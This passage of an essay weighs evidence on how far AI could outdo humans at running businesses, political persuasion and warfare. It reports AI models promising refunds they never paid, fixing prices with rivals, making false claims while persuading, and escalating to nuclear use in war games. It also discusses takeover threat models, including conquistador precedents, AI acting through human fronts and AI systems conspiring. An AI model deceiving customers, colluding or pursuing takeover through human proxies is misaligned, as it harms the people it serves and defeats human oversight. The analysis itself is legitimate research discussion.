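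The shop was a poor test of how well an AI system can compete. Most customers were Anthropic employees, and many enjoyed trying to trick the AI. The shop had no serious competitor, and no human ran one under the same conditions for comparison. Its failures show what those models could not do in 2025, but they are not evidence of a limit on how well anyone can run a shop.

Andon Labs also built Vending-Bench (2025), a simulation in which a model runs a vending machine for months. On average, the best early models finished with more money than the one person who tried the task, but that person tried it only once. The models were unreliable. In one run, Claude decided that the business had closed and tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime. People rarely make this kind of mistake, and in a real business, one could cost more than months of good pricing had earned.

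A harder version followed in late 2025, and Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy would earn many times what the leading models were then making. In early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 set a new record, partly by promising refunds that it never paid. When several models ran competing machines, it also arranged with rivals to fix prices. The simulation did not include lawsuits, regulators or a lasting loss of reputation, so some behaviour that increased profit in the simulation could ruin a real company.

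Market trials with real money have been even less informative. In autumn 2025 the company Nof1 ran Alpha Arena, a contest in which leading language models each received the same sum to trade cryptocurrency derivatives for a few weeks. Most lost a large part of it, though a few made a profit. Cryptocurrency prices tend to rise and fall together, so even a model that traded hundreds of times was making only a handful of independent bets, far too few to tell skill from luck. Anyone with a system that could reliably beat the market would also have good reason to stay out of a public contest, because rivals who copied its trades would soon remove the profit.

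## Political persuasion and campaigns

A trader can profit from a good prediction without convincing anyone else, but a politician gains power only with the support of voters, allies or officials. Barak and Edelman doubt that greater intelligence helps much in winning that support. They compare it to getting a bone away from a dog or a toy away from a child, where being far cleverer makes surprisingly little difference.

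There are good reasons to doubt that political persuasion can go far beyond human skill. Most voters already favour one side, pay little attention to politics and distrust people who obviously want something from them. Those who do change their minds may change them back within weeks. Rival campaigns also answer each other's messages, so even a brilliant argument may only cancel out an opponent's. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not outdo trained people at persuasion or forecasting.

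In the comments on Barak and Edelman's essay, Vanessa Kosoy replied that anyone who has studied history or politics knows that manipulation has had enormous effects. She added that getting a bone from a dog is probably easy if you are completely ruthless. Another commenter said that people get dogs to do all sorts of things through years of training, and that nobody can talk a rock into anything because arguments only work on a listener with some complexity. By that reasoning, people may be easier for a clever speaker to persuade than dogs.

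History shows that manipulation can work on a large scale, but it doesn't show how much of the result came from skill. Successful demagogues often had the help of a party, newspapers or an economic crisis, and historians write less about equally eloquent people who failed. Experiments are better at separating the effect of the message from the effect of the circumstances.

### What campaigns achieve without AI

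In a typical field experiment on campaigning, researchers choose at random which voters receive a visit, call or leaflet, and later ask everyone how they will vote. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018). Their best estimate was that campaign contact has, on average, no effect on which candidate Americans choose in a general election.

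They found two exceptions. Campaigns did change votes when a candidate held an unusually unpopular position and the other side worked unusually hard to find the voters who would care about it. Contact long before election day also had a measurable effect at first, but it faded before the vote.

An average of zero could mean that almost nothing moves voters in a general election, or that campaigners are bad at moving them. Some evidence supports the second explanation. Broockman, Kalla and two colleagues found in 2024 that political professionals were poor at predicting which messages would persuade the public. A campaigner who could predict this well would have an advantage, but a small one if even the best messages do little.

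### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The first large experiments on AI persuasion tested single written messages. In one such study, published in 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that the largest language models were only slightly more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. Most of the larger models' advantage came from writing coherently and staying on topic, so making a model larger added little once it could do both reliably.

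Conversation turned out to have more room for improvement. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and their ratings were compared with those of people who had no persuasive conversation. A ten-point shift on this scale does not mean that 10% of people changed sides.

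| Change | Extra shift in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.5 |
| Picking the most promising of at least 12 possible replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Information about the listener | 0.4 |

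Better methods helped more than greater scale, as they did for the Fog of War chess program Obscuro. Information about the listener helped only a little, which is surprising because many people fear that AI will persuade by tailoring its arguments to each person.

The persuasive models made many claims, and more of those claims were false. When the newer version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a model with every advantage they tested would shift agreement by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average model. Almost 30% of the more persuasive model's claims would be inaccurate. The false claims were probably a side effect of making the models persuasive, because telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive.

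In December 2025 *Nature* published experiments by Hause Lin and colleagues on whether AI can influence people's choice of candidate, which is usually harder to change than their opinions on policy. People in the United States, Canada and Poland talked with an AI model that argued for one of the leading candidates. The conversations changed both attitudes and voting intentions in all three countries, according to a notice from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025). The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the results may not carry over to a real campaign.

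Chatbots seem to have become more persuasive than ordinary campaign material within about a year. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found in two experiments with 10,417 Americans that models from 2024 and early 2025 were about as persuasive as campaign videos. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that by March 2026, seven newer models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

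### Chatbots against trained persuaders

Outperforming an advertisement is a weak test of an AI's persuasiveness, because an advertisement can't respond to what people say. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several leading models with human persuaders. The humans had good reason to try hard, because the best of them won prizes of up to £1,000. Each participant exchanged text messages with either a person or an AI and was not told which.

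| Persuader | Shift in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament among 1,154 online workers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had chosen the issues themselves and spent about eight paid hours researching them. Many then spent another eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. This may have helped a little, but the AI still led by 4.1 points.

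None of the 275 people in these comparisons was clearly better than the AI. Once luck is accounted for, people in the same group typically differed by less than a point, while the AI was four points above the best individual. The leading chess and Stratego players were also close to one another in skill and far below what was possible.

The AI's advantage over the debaters came from speed. It replied in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did as well as the coached debaters. In StarCraft, too, AI limited to human speed matched the experts without clearly beating them.

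That gives some support to the sceptics' view that the best people already argue about as well as anyone can. But real campaigns don't limit how fast a program can write, so its advantage is real wherever people argue by text. Human campaigners could close part of the gap by pasting in prepared answers, which the experiment did not allow. Nobody has run the same comparison face to face, where a listener can't take in 300 words in a second.

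Persuading people to give up money is closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind. In the last experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI by 21.3 pence. This is only weak evidence against the prediction, because the sum was tiny and many people are glad to give to charity, so donating is a poor model of acting against one's own interests.

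### Getting people to act

Changing someone's opinion does not necessarily change what they do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their name and email address. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

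Different approaches worked best for changing opinions and for getting signatures. Giving facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get people to sign. The change in opinion came mainly from people who had disagreed, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already agreed.

A campaign might therefore gain more by getting its own supporters to vote than by converting the other side's. Kalla and Broockman's average effect of zero does not rule this out, because it concerns which candidate people choose, not whether they vote. But the evidence from petitions may not apply to voting, which can take much longer than the minute or two needed to sign a petition.

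### Why so little of the effect reaches the ballot

Participants in these experiments were paid to pay attention. To test persuasion without that incentive, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot and gave it to 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who were paid to use it but could talk about whatever they liked. For eight weeks, some used a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. Others used an ordinary version and then had one openly persuasive conversation about the same policy.

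The single open conversation moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved it by one point, which could easily be chance, though a more sensitive three-question measure showed a small effect.

The chatbot had few openings to raise the policy. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants never encountered the policy, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics. A passing remark was also much weaker than a sustained argument, since the estimated effect on people who did receive the argument was less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Users also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

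A company could try harder than this to persuade users, for example by training the model to persuade instead of only instructing it to. But Velez and colleagues point out that a stronger effort is easier to detect, by users or by outsiders who compare the chatbot's answers over time.

Much of the effect of a successful conversation also fades. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, support for a policy rose by about 13 percentage points straight after the conversation, but only about five points of that rise remained five weeks later. In the debater study's follow-up after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

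None of these AI experiments had a rival persuader argue the other side to the same person. The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested opposing written messages in 2010. The messages cancelled out when people received them together, but when they arrived days or weeks apart, most people gave more weight to the latest one. So if both parties have equally good chatbots, the advantage may go to the party whose chatbot talks to voters last before the vote.

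### A worked example

Suppose a campaign invites all four million voters in a state to talk with its chatbot five weeks before an election. When Chen and colleagues advertised a chatbot through Meta, Facebook's parent company, and offered $1 for a conversation, 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement had a real exchange with it. The example below uses that rate, the 21-point shift from the open conversation about basic income, and the decline from 13 points to five. It also assumes the rival campaign wins back half of the remaining converts.

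| Stage | Share who remain | People |
|---|---|---|
| See the invitation | | 4,000,000 |
| Have a conversation | 0.9% | 35,400 |
| Change their answer | 21% | 7,400 |
| Still hold the new view after five weeks | 38% | 2,900 |
| Resist the rival's reply | 50% | 1,400 |

The campaign gains about 1,400 votes, or 0.04% of the total. Even that is probably an overestimate, because most people have weaker opinions about basic income than about the candidates in a general election.

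Suppose the company behind a popular chatbot favours the same candidate, and 40% of the voters use it. If hidden persuasion moves 1% of those users, the candidate gains 16,000 votes. Hidden persuasion is about a twentieth as effective per person but reaches 45 times as many people, and its effect does not have to last another five weeks. The true effect could be zero, but the example shows why control of a widely used service may matter more than eloquence.

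Cost estimates are just as sensitive to the assumptions. Chen and colleagues put the cost of a vote at $48 to $74 with a chatbot, compared with $100 with video advertisements. But they assumed that the videos would be only 1% as effective in real life as in the experiment, and that the chatbot would be just as effective in both. The median expert they asked guessed 14% for the videos. If both were 14% as effective in real life, a vote would cost about $7 with videos and between $340 and $530 with a chatbot.

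### When a small shift is enough

A voter who switches sides changes the margin by two votes, since one candidate loses a vote and the other gains it. Moving 16,000 of four million voters therefore changes the margin by up to 32,000 votes, or 0.8 percentage points. If the candidate's margin without this help was equally likely to be anything from a ten-point loss to a ten-point win, a 0.8-point shift would raise the chance of winning from 50% to 54%, a gain of about 28 Elo points.

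Some elections are far closer. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly six million. The 1,400 votes in the example would have changed that result. But almost anything could have changed it, including the weather, and no campaign could have known beforehand that Florida would be so close.

An advantage of this size would not let anyone win elections at will, but it could matter if one company favored the same side everywhere, because a few close seats sometimes decide who controls a legislature. The winners could then use their power to improve their chances in the next election, for example by redrawing electoral districts.

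### AI in the 2026 midterms

American campaigns had begun using AI to hold text conversations with voters before the November 2026 midterm elections, according to press reports cited in the debater study. Voters could also consult chatbots on their own, but Velez and colleagues classified only about 0.7% of the conversations on their platform in August and September as about the midterms. At that rate, someone who had ten conversations a week for eight weeks would discuss the midterms less than once on average.

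Anthropic's figures for its chatbot Claude are similar. In the last week of September, about 0.5% of American conversations concerned elections or voting, and about one in 10,000 included a request for advice on how to vote. People who bring up politics with a chatbot are also likely to be the most politically engaged, and their views tend to be the hardest to change.

The hidden-persuasion experiment came closest to measuring an effect on the midterms, since it ended five weeks before election day and its participants were registered voters. But it measured support for a policy, not votes for candidates, so it can't show whether AI changed the result of any race.

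### What trials can't measure

Skill at negotiating coalitions and timing elections may decide who governs, and the evidence for it consists mostly of individual stories. Researchers can test a message on thousands of voters, but they can't repeat a coalition negotiation with different negotiators or randomly assign the date on which a prime minister calls an election.

In July 1870, the Prussian leader Otto von Bismarck received a telegram about a conversation between his king and the French ambassador. He shortened it so that it read like an insult and gave it to the press. France declared war within a week, and the southern German states sided with Prussia. Bismarck had to know whom the wording would anger and when, but he did not have to move general public opinion by much. The two countries were already close to war, so nobody can say how much difference the telegram made.

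A modest advantage in persuasion could also matter more when the goal is to win over a few key people. In the debater study, 48% of people who had opposed a position supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24–34% across the groups of human persuaders. Suppose a bill needs the votes of at least three out of five opposed legislators, and each decides independently. A persuader who converts 48% of opponents would get enough votes 46% of the time, while one who converts 30% would succeed only 16% of the time. Real legislators would be much harder to convert because they answer to parties, donors and advisers, but a good persuader's relative advantage over a mediocre one would still grow with each additional vote needed.

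Existing programs have not shown superhuman skill in this kind of politics. Cicero was less persuasive than people in Diplomacy, and rivals in that game could also unite against a leader. Much political persuasion happens between people who have known each other for years, whereas the persuaders in the experiments were strangers.

An AI system might not need to build all that trust itself. Kosoy suggested that it could work through a human front, and that many people would volunteer if the arrangement brought them wealth and status. The system would then have to persuade only a few people directly. The human front could supply the personal relationships, party membership and legal right to hold office that the system lacked.

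## War

An army can remove a leader who won office by persuasion. Skill in war is hard to measure because the side with the better commanders may also have more soldiers, better weapons or better luck. Military analysts therefore estimate the expected result of a battle from each side's numbers and weapons, and look for skill in the difference between that estimate and the actual result.

### Lanchester's square law

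The British engineer Frederick Lanchester devised the best-known model of this kind during the First World War. It assumes that every soldier can aim at any enemy, and that the soldiers on each side put enemies out of action at a steady rate. If there are R red soldiers who each destroy r enemies an hour, and G green soldiers who each destroy g, then

dR/dt = −gG and dG/dt = −rR

MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, divides one equation by the other and integrates to show that rR² − gG² stays constant throughout the battle. If this quantity starts positive, green must run out of soldiers first. A side's fighting strength is therefore its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its numbers. Numbers are squared because a larger side both fires more shots and gives the enemy more targets to get through.

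Suppose each side has 1,000 soldiers and green's are 20% more effective. Green destroys the whole red force and keeps 1,000 × √(1 − 1/1.2), or about 408 soldiers. Its small edge compounds, as small leads do in real-time strategy games, because every red loss reduces the fire that green faces. But green's soldiers would have to be four times as effective to match a red force twice their size, and a hundred times as effective to match one ten times their size.

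The model does not include luck. If every shot hit or missed at random, a rough calculation suggests that the side with the 20% edge would still win more than 99% of battles this size, because thousands of small accidents average out. A side with only a 1% edge would win about 58%. Luck that affects a whole army at once, such as a sudden fog, does not average out.

MacKay also gives an example of what a good general can add. Suppose 1,000 green soldiers, each three times as effective as a red one, face 2,000 reds. Red wins with 1,000 soldiers left. But if green can catch the reds in two separate groups of 1,000, it beats the first group with 816 of its soldiers left and the second with 577. Green turns a total defeat into a total victory by changing only who fights whom and when. The red general, however, will try to keep the army together.

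### How well the law fits real battles

Analysts still use Lanchester's equations, including for the war in Ukraine, according to *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025). But when Lucas and Turkes tested them on daily data from two of the largest battles of the Second World War, in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (2004), the square law did no better than rival laws, and none of them fitted well. *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) also found that the square law did not fit the Ardennes data.

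MacKay thinks this is to be expected, because the law describes one continuous mass fight, while armies usually fight many small engagements, and nobody keeps accurate hourly records during a battle. Under one rival law, which is linear, strength grows in proportion to numbers. It suits hand-to-hand fighting, where each soldier can fight only one enemy at a time, and artillery fire into an area where the gunners cannot see their targets. MacKay also cites an analysis of many battles which implies that strength grows as numbers raised to the power of only 0.7.

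| Exponent on numbers | Effectiveness needed to match twice the numbers | Survivors from 1,000 with a 20% edge and equal numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (square law) | 4 times | 408 |
| 1 (linear law) | 2 times | 167 |
| 0.7 (many battles) | 1.6 times | 77 |

A small, skilled force has a better chance against a large one when the exponent is lower. Estimates of the exponent vary so much between battles that MacKay considers the general formula of little use for predicting a particular battle.

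The square law may also not apply to a small force with a very large advantage. Suppose 1,000 soldiers, each 50 times as effective as an enemy soldier, face 10,000. The square law predicts that the smaller force will lose. But if the 10,000 get in each other's way and can't all use their weapons at once, MacKay's alternative equations imply that the larger force will be down to about 800 by the time the smaller one has lost half its soldiers.

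### Differences between national armies

Trevor Dupuy, an American soldier and military historian, tried to measure fighting skill from the results of real battles. Dupuy (1997), in *Technology and the Human Factor in War*, calculates it as

combat effectiveness = actual ratio of combat power / expected ratio of combat power

The expected ratio depends on numbers, weapons and circumstances such as a defensive position. The actual ratio depends on casualties, ground gained or held, and whether each side achieved its mission. At Antietam in the American Civil War, for example, Robert E. Lee had 39,000 men and George McClellan had 89,000. Allowing for Lee's defensive position, Dupuy expected the Confederates to have 0.71 times the Union's combat power, but he calculated from the result that they had 1.16 times as much. That gives Lee's army a relative effectiveness of 1.63. Dupuy believed that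 the soldiers on both sides were equally good, so he credited the whole difference to Lee.

| Comparison | Relative effectiveness |
|---|---|
| Germans against the Western Allies, 1943–45 | about 1.2 |
| Lee's army against McClellan's, 1862 | 1.63 |
| A German tank corps against Soviet forces at Kursk, 1943 | 2.4 |
| British against Argentine ground forces, 1982 | probably 2.5 to 4 |

An effectiveness of 1.2 means that 100 German soldiers were worth 120 Allied ones. This is a larger edge than the 20% in the Lanchester example, because under the square law each German would have to be 1.2², or 1.44, times as effective as an Allied soldier for 100 to match 120. That is close to Dupuy's finding that the Germans inflicted casualties at about 1.5 times the Allied rate.

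The weakness of this method is that it counts as skill everything the model leaves out. If the formula gives tanks too little weight, the side with more tanks will appear more skilful. One battle also isn't enough to distinguish a good general from a lucky one, so the credit Dupuy gives Lee for Antietam is little more than a guess.

Dupuy's claims about the Germans led to a long dispute. Lawrence (2020), in *Their Wehrmacht was Better than our Army*, recalls that a number of American officers attacked him over them in the 1980s. One objection is that the Germans did well because they were usually defending. Lawrence, who runs the institute named after Dupuy, answers that they had the same advantage when they attacked. He concedes that many German units had deteriorated by the end of the war, which makes it hard to tell from late battles whether the Allies were improving or the Germans were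 getting worse.

Mansoor (2006), an American colonel, argues against Dupuy in *The GI Offensive in Europe*. He cites Keith Bonn's study of a campaign in the Vosges mountains in the winter of 1944–45, in which an American army beat the Germans without greater numbers or much air support, in terrain and weather that favoured the defence. He also cites the historian Richard Overy, who thinks the Allies had closed the gap in quality by 1944. Mansoor accepts that German units were outstanding at tactics, but says the German army was poor at supply, intelligence and cooperation between the services.

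The two views are compatible, since an army can be better at fighting battles but worse at winning wars. Dupuy makes this point about Vietnam, where the Americans arguably won every battle but lost the war. His figures also suggest that many armies fight far below the best human standard. Even if he overestimated the gap at Kursk by half, the gap was still large, and he thought the two sides' technology was nearly equal. But he compared only human armies, so his figures can't show how much better an army could be than the best of them.

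### The Battle of 73 Easting

In *Military Power* (2004), the political scientist Stephen Biddle argues that how armies use their forces matters more than how many soldiers they have or how advanced their weapons are. In the methods he thinks decide modern land battles, troops spread out, hide, move in small groups while others keep the enemy under fire, and combine infantry, tanks and artillery. Armies that do this well can survive weapons that destroy armies that do it badly.

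His best-known case is the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition of 795,000 troops drove Iraq out of Kuwait and lost 240 people to the enemy. *Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle, 1996) reports that this loss rate was less than a tenth of Israel's in its 1967 victory. All published forecasts of coalition losses had been too high, the best by a factor of three and most by a factor of more than ten.

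One of the heaviest fights took place on 26 February near a line on the map called 73 Easting. A troop of nine American tanks and 12 lighter armoured vehicles met the main Iraqi position in a sandstorm and attacked at once. In about 40 minutes it hit 37 Iraqi tanks and 32 other armoured vehicles. By the end of the battle, the Americans had destroyed 113 Iraqi armoured vehicles and lost one of their own and one soldier to Iraqi fire.

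Many people attributed such results to American technology, while others thought the Iraqis had hardly fought. Mueller, in *The Perfect Enemy*, complains that American analysts tend to ignore the enemy's part in a war. Biddle rejects both explanations. The Iraqi units at 73 Easting returned fire and counterattacked, and at least 600 of their force's tanks had survived the bombing, more than the whole German army had in Normandy in July 1944. American marines with tanks from the 1960s lost fewer tanks than the army did with its newest ones.

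Biddle concludes that skill and technology multiplied each other's effects. The Iraqis made mistakes, such as preparing their positions poorly, and the new weapons let the Americans exploit every mistake. To test this, he used a computer simulation in which analysts had reconstructed the battle vehicle by vehicle. He reports in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (Biddle, 1997) that American losses rose about tenfold when he gave them older technology. He argues that they would also have suffered heavy losses with the new technology if the Iraqis had made no mistakes.

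Four analysts disagreed with Biddle. Daryl Press argued that either superior skill or superior technology would have been enough on its own. He cited one battle in which marines with older equipment repelled an Iraqi attack without loss, and another in which American tanks won at close range. Biddle replied that the marines were mostly defending, which is easier, and that the Iraqi gunners in the second battle were terrible. At least 76 of their tanks scored only between four and 11 hits at point-blank range. Thomas Keaney put more weight on air power, and Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts put more on the coalition's better knowledge of where everyone was.

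Biddle better explains why the losses were so low. But Press came closer to asking who would have won, which matters more to anyone interested in who ends up with power. The two hardly differ on who would have won, because Biddle agrees that Israel's superior skill was enough to produce a one-sided victory in 1967. A large difference in skill can therefore decide a short war between armies with similar equipment. But one side fought badly in both wars, so neither war shows how much a better army would gain against a very good one.

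### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

The conquests of the early sixteenth century are striking examples of small forces taking over large states. Kokotajlo (2020) uses them in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* to argue that an AI system would not need more power than the rest of the world combined to take over.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. He took the Aztec emperor hostage in his own palace, then defeated a Spanish force twice the size of his own that had come to arrest him, and absorbed its men. After the Aztecs drove him out of their capital, he gathered allies among peoples who resented their rule, and he took the city in 1521. Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and an epidemic. He invited the emperor to a meeting, ambushed him and ruled through him for months.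 Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, and some of his enemies had more cannon than he did, but between 1506 and 1513 he seized enough ports to control much of the trade in the Indian Ocean.

Kokotajlo thinks better technology explains only part of this. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment and trained them to use it. He suspects that the Europeans were also better at strategy and diplomacy because they had done this sort of thing before, while the people they met had not. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes conquest as a diplomatic process. A conqueror can begin with a small victory, which brings allies for the next battle, and defeated rivals can become allies too.

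The square law shows how much depended on those allies. Without them, Cortés would have had about 1,000 Spaniards against at least 80,000 defenders in the final assault on the capital, and each Spaniard would have had to be 6,400 times as effective as an Aztec to match the defenders. But Cortés also had between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, so the two armies were probably of similar size.

This supports Kokotajlo's point that the Spaniards did not start with enough strength to conquer Mexico, but also makes their part in the victory less clear. A commenter on his talk, drawing on Matthew Restall's history *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, argued that native peoples were looking for allies against one another, and that the conquerors left much of the existing power structure in place for years. The Tlaxcalans, Cortés's main allies, could reasonably have thought they were using him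 to defeat an old enemy, though they were wrong about who would rule afterwards.

Many historians give disease a large role. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* attributes the fall of the Aztec capital to smallpox as much as to military resources and strategy. Kokotajlo answers that smallpox arrived after Cortés had held the emperor captive and fled the city, that it also killed Cortés's allies, and that no epidemic helped Afonso. These are good replies, but the three cases still differ somewhat and don't form a single pattern. Pizarro depended on an empire in chaos, and Afonso took ports rather than whole countries. Commenters also argued that Portuguese ships gave Afonso a decisive advantage at sea, and that steel and horses gave the Spaniards a larger advantage on land than Kokotajlo allows.

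Luck is harder to rule out. Kokotajlo acknowledges that Cortés's men were nearly wiped out several times, and that perhaps a dozen other expeditions wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. He argues that three such conquests from one small region within 30 years can't all be coincidence. This is convincing evidence that the Europeans had some real advantage, but it doesn't show that the advantage was strategic skill, because every one of these expeditions also had European weapons and ships.

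### Why one soldier can't take a city

Jenner and Treutlein's post about AI risk claimed that people will keep building more capable AI systems until one can overpower humanity. A commenter disagreed, noting that soldiers have also become more capable as guns and missiles replaced swords. The commenter argued that a modern force much smaller than Pizarro's 168 soldiers could probably defeat the Inca empire of 1532. By Jenner and Treutlein's reasoning, a single soldier should eventually be able to take over the world, but no single soldier today can take even a small city.

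The commenter explains that the threshold rises because everyone else gets better weapons too. A soldier who wants power has to persuade much of the army to join a coup, and such plots often fail because the plotters can't trust one another. People willing to break their oaths to the state may also break their promises to each other. AI systems might face the same problem, and people could use some of them to keep the others in check.

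One author admitted that the post had not dealt with this point well, but was still worried. The author expected AI systems to improve much faster than people get better at controlling them, and thought it pretty likely that the systems would conspire at some point. The commenter had already allowed that they might, since AI systems have a lot in common, especially if they are copies of one another. The analogy with soldiers is therefore reassuring only while capable AI systems are widely available and do not conspire. Pizarro had an advantage that the Incas had no time to overcome. They later destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but by then the Spaniards held the capital.

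### AI in air combat and drone racing

AI systems have already matched or beaten experts at some combat skills. In August 2020 DARPA, the American military's research agency, held the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest between programs flying simulated F-16 fighters. The winner, from the small company Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot in five simulated fights out of five. If the two had been equally good, the program would have won all five fights about 3% of the time.

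The conditions favoured the program. It always knew exactly where its opponent was, the planes had only guns, and nobody could die. It often won by flying head-on at the pilot's plane and firing, which training rules forbid because of the risk of a collision. The pilot could not fully adapt within five short fights.

Real flights followed in September 2023, when an AI system flew a modified F-16 in practice dogfights against a human pilot in another F-16. Safety pilots were on board but did not have to take over. DARPA announced the tests the following April without saying who had won. In 2025 Saab and Helsing let an AI system fly a Swedish Gripen fighter in practice combat at long range, which is closer than dogfighting to how modern jets would fight. These tests showed that AI can fly such missions in real aircraft, but the published accounts don't show that it flies them better than people.

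Drone racing tests real flying and has a clear result. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann et al., 2023) describes Swift, a drone that raced three human champions around an indoor course using its onboard camera and computer. Swift won 15 of 25 races, which corresponds to a lead of about 70 Elo points. Luck could explain that lead over so few races, but Swift also flew the fastest lap by about half a second. It reacted in about 40 milliseconds, compared with 220 for expert pilots. However, it had trained on that course, and a change in the lighting could have disrupted it.

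In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology won a knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi against human pilots, including three former world champions. It had a single forward-facing camera and flew at up to 96 kilometres an hour. The tournament had too few races to measure the drone's lead precisely, but a program had now beaten some of the world's best pilots at an event its developers did not run.

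Part of this advantage comes from reaction time, as it did for the early StarCraft programs. Faster reactions also matter in battle, because a side whose drones react five times as fast as the enemy's pilots can destroy more enemy aircraft. That side can also copy the program onto thousands of drones, whereas training a skilled pilot takes years. But the enemy can build such drones too, or jam the drones' cameras and radios, and there was no jamming in these contests.

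### Language models in war games

Governments have long used war games to rehearse decisions about crises, and researchers have recently had language models play them. Rivera and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had models run eight imaginary countries. All five models they tested tended to escalate conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

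*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared models with 214 national security experts in an invented crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts' but differed on particular actions. The models also played much the same way whether the people they simulated were described as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne had three newer models play 21 nuclear crises against one another. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games.

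These experiments measure how models behave more than how well they play. A high escalation score does not mean that a model played badly, because a threat can make an opponent back down, but it does not mean that the model played well either. In Payne's games one side could win, but the models played only each other, so the results can't show whether any of them would beat a good human strategist. The models may also have treated the crisis as fiction. A test of skill would need expert human opponents, a score that both sides accept in advance, and many repetitions.

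### Why strategy is harder to measure

There is fairly good evidence of room above human level in close-range combat. The simulated dogfights and drone races have clear winners, and the programs could practise millions of times. Strategy includes choosing which wars to fight, when to start them, whom to ally with and how to keep an army supplied. Wars are too rare and too different from one another for anyone to measure skill at these decisions by counting victories.

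The wars that happen are also a biased sample. A government that expects to lose badly often gives way without fighting, so wars tend to occur when both sides think they have a chance. That makes the results look closer, and more dependent on luck, than they would if countries fought at random. A brilliant strategist might get what they wanted through a threat or an alliance, and that success would not appear in a list of wars.

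Even the result of a war can be hard to judge. The coalition won the Gulf War in six weeks, but Biddle calls its political outcome disappointing. Germany defeated France quickly in 1940, but within two years it was fighting Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States at the same time. Better tactics could not make up for that choice of enemies. A strategist could have seen the danger without predicting events far ahead, so some of the largest mistakes in war may be avoidable even if strategists can forecast only a short way ahead.

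Nuclear weapons limit what either kind of skill can achieve. A country that could win every battle against a nuclear power might still be unable to conquer it, because the loser could destroy the winner's cities. To prevent that, an attacker would have to disable the weapons or persuade the people who control them not to use them, and it might get only one attempt.

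## Science and technology

Nuclear weapons grew out of an experiment in Berlin in December 1938, when the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found signs that uranium atoms had split. Less than seven years later, American bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and no Japanese general could have made up for them by commanding better. Unlike a chess player, who has to use the pieces on the board, a country at war can invent new weapons. In Lanchester's model, a good general changes which soldiers meet, while a new weapon changes how many enemies each soldier can destroy.

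So even if the sceptics are right about strategy, an AI system no better than human generals at planning a campaign might still win by inventing a weapon or a codebreaking method that nobody else had.

Grace describes what science might look like if AI has little room to exceed human skill. In this scenario, science has "a brief golden age" that ends once AI has made the discoveries it brought within reach. Progress is extremely fast only in fields where thinking was the main bottleneck, which she says was not the case in medicine.

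### Amdahl's law

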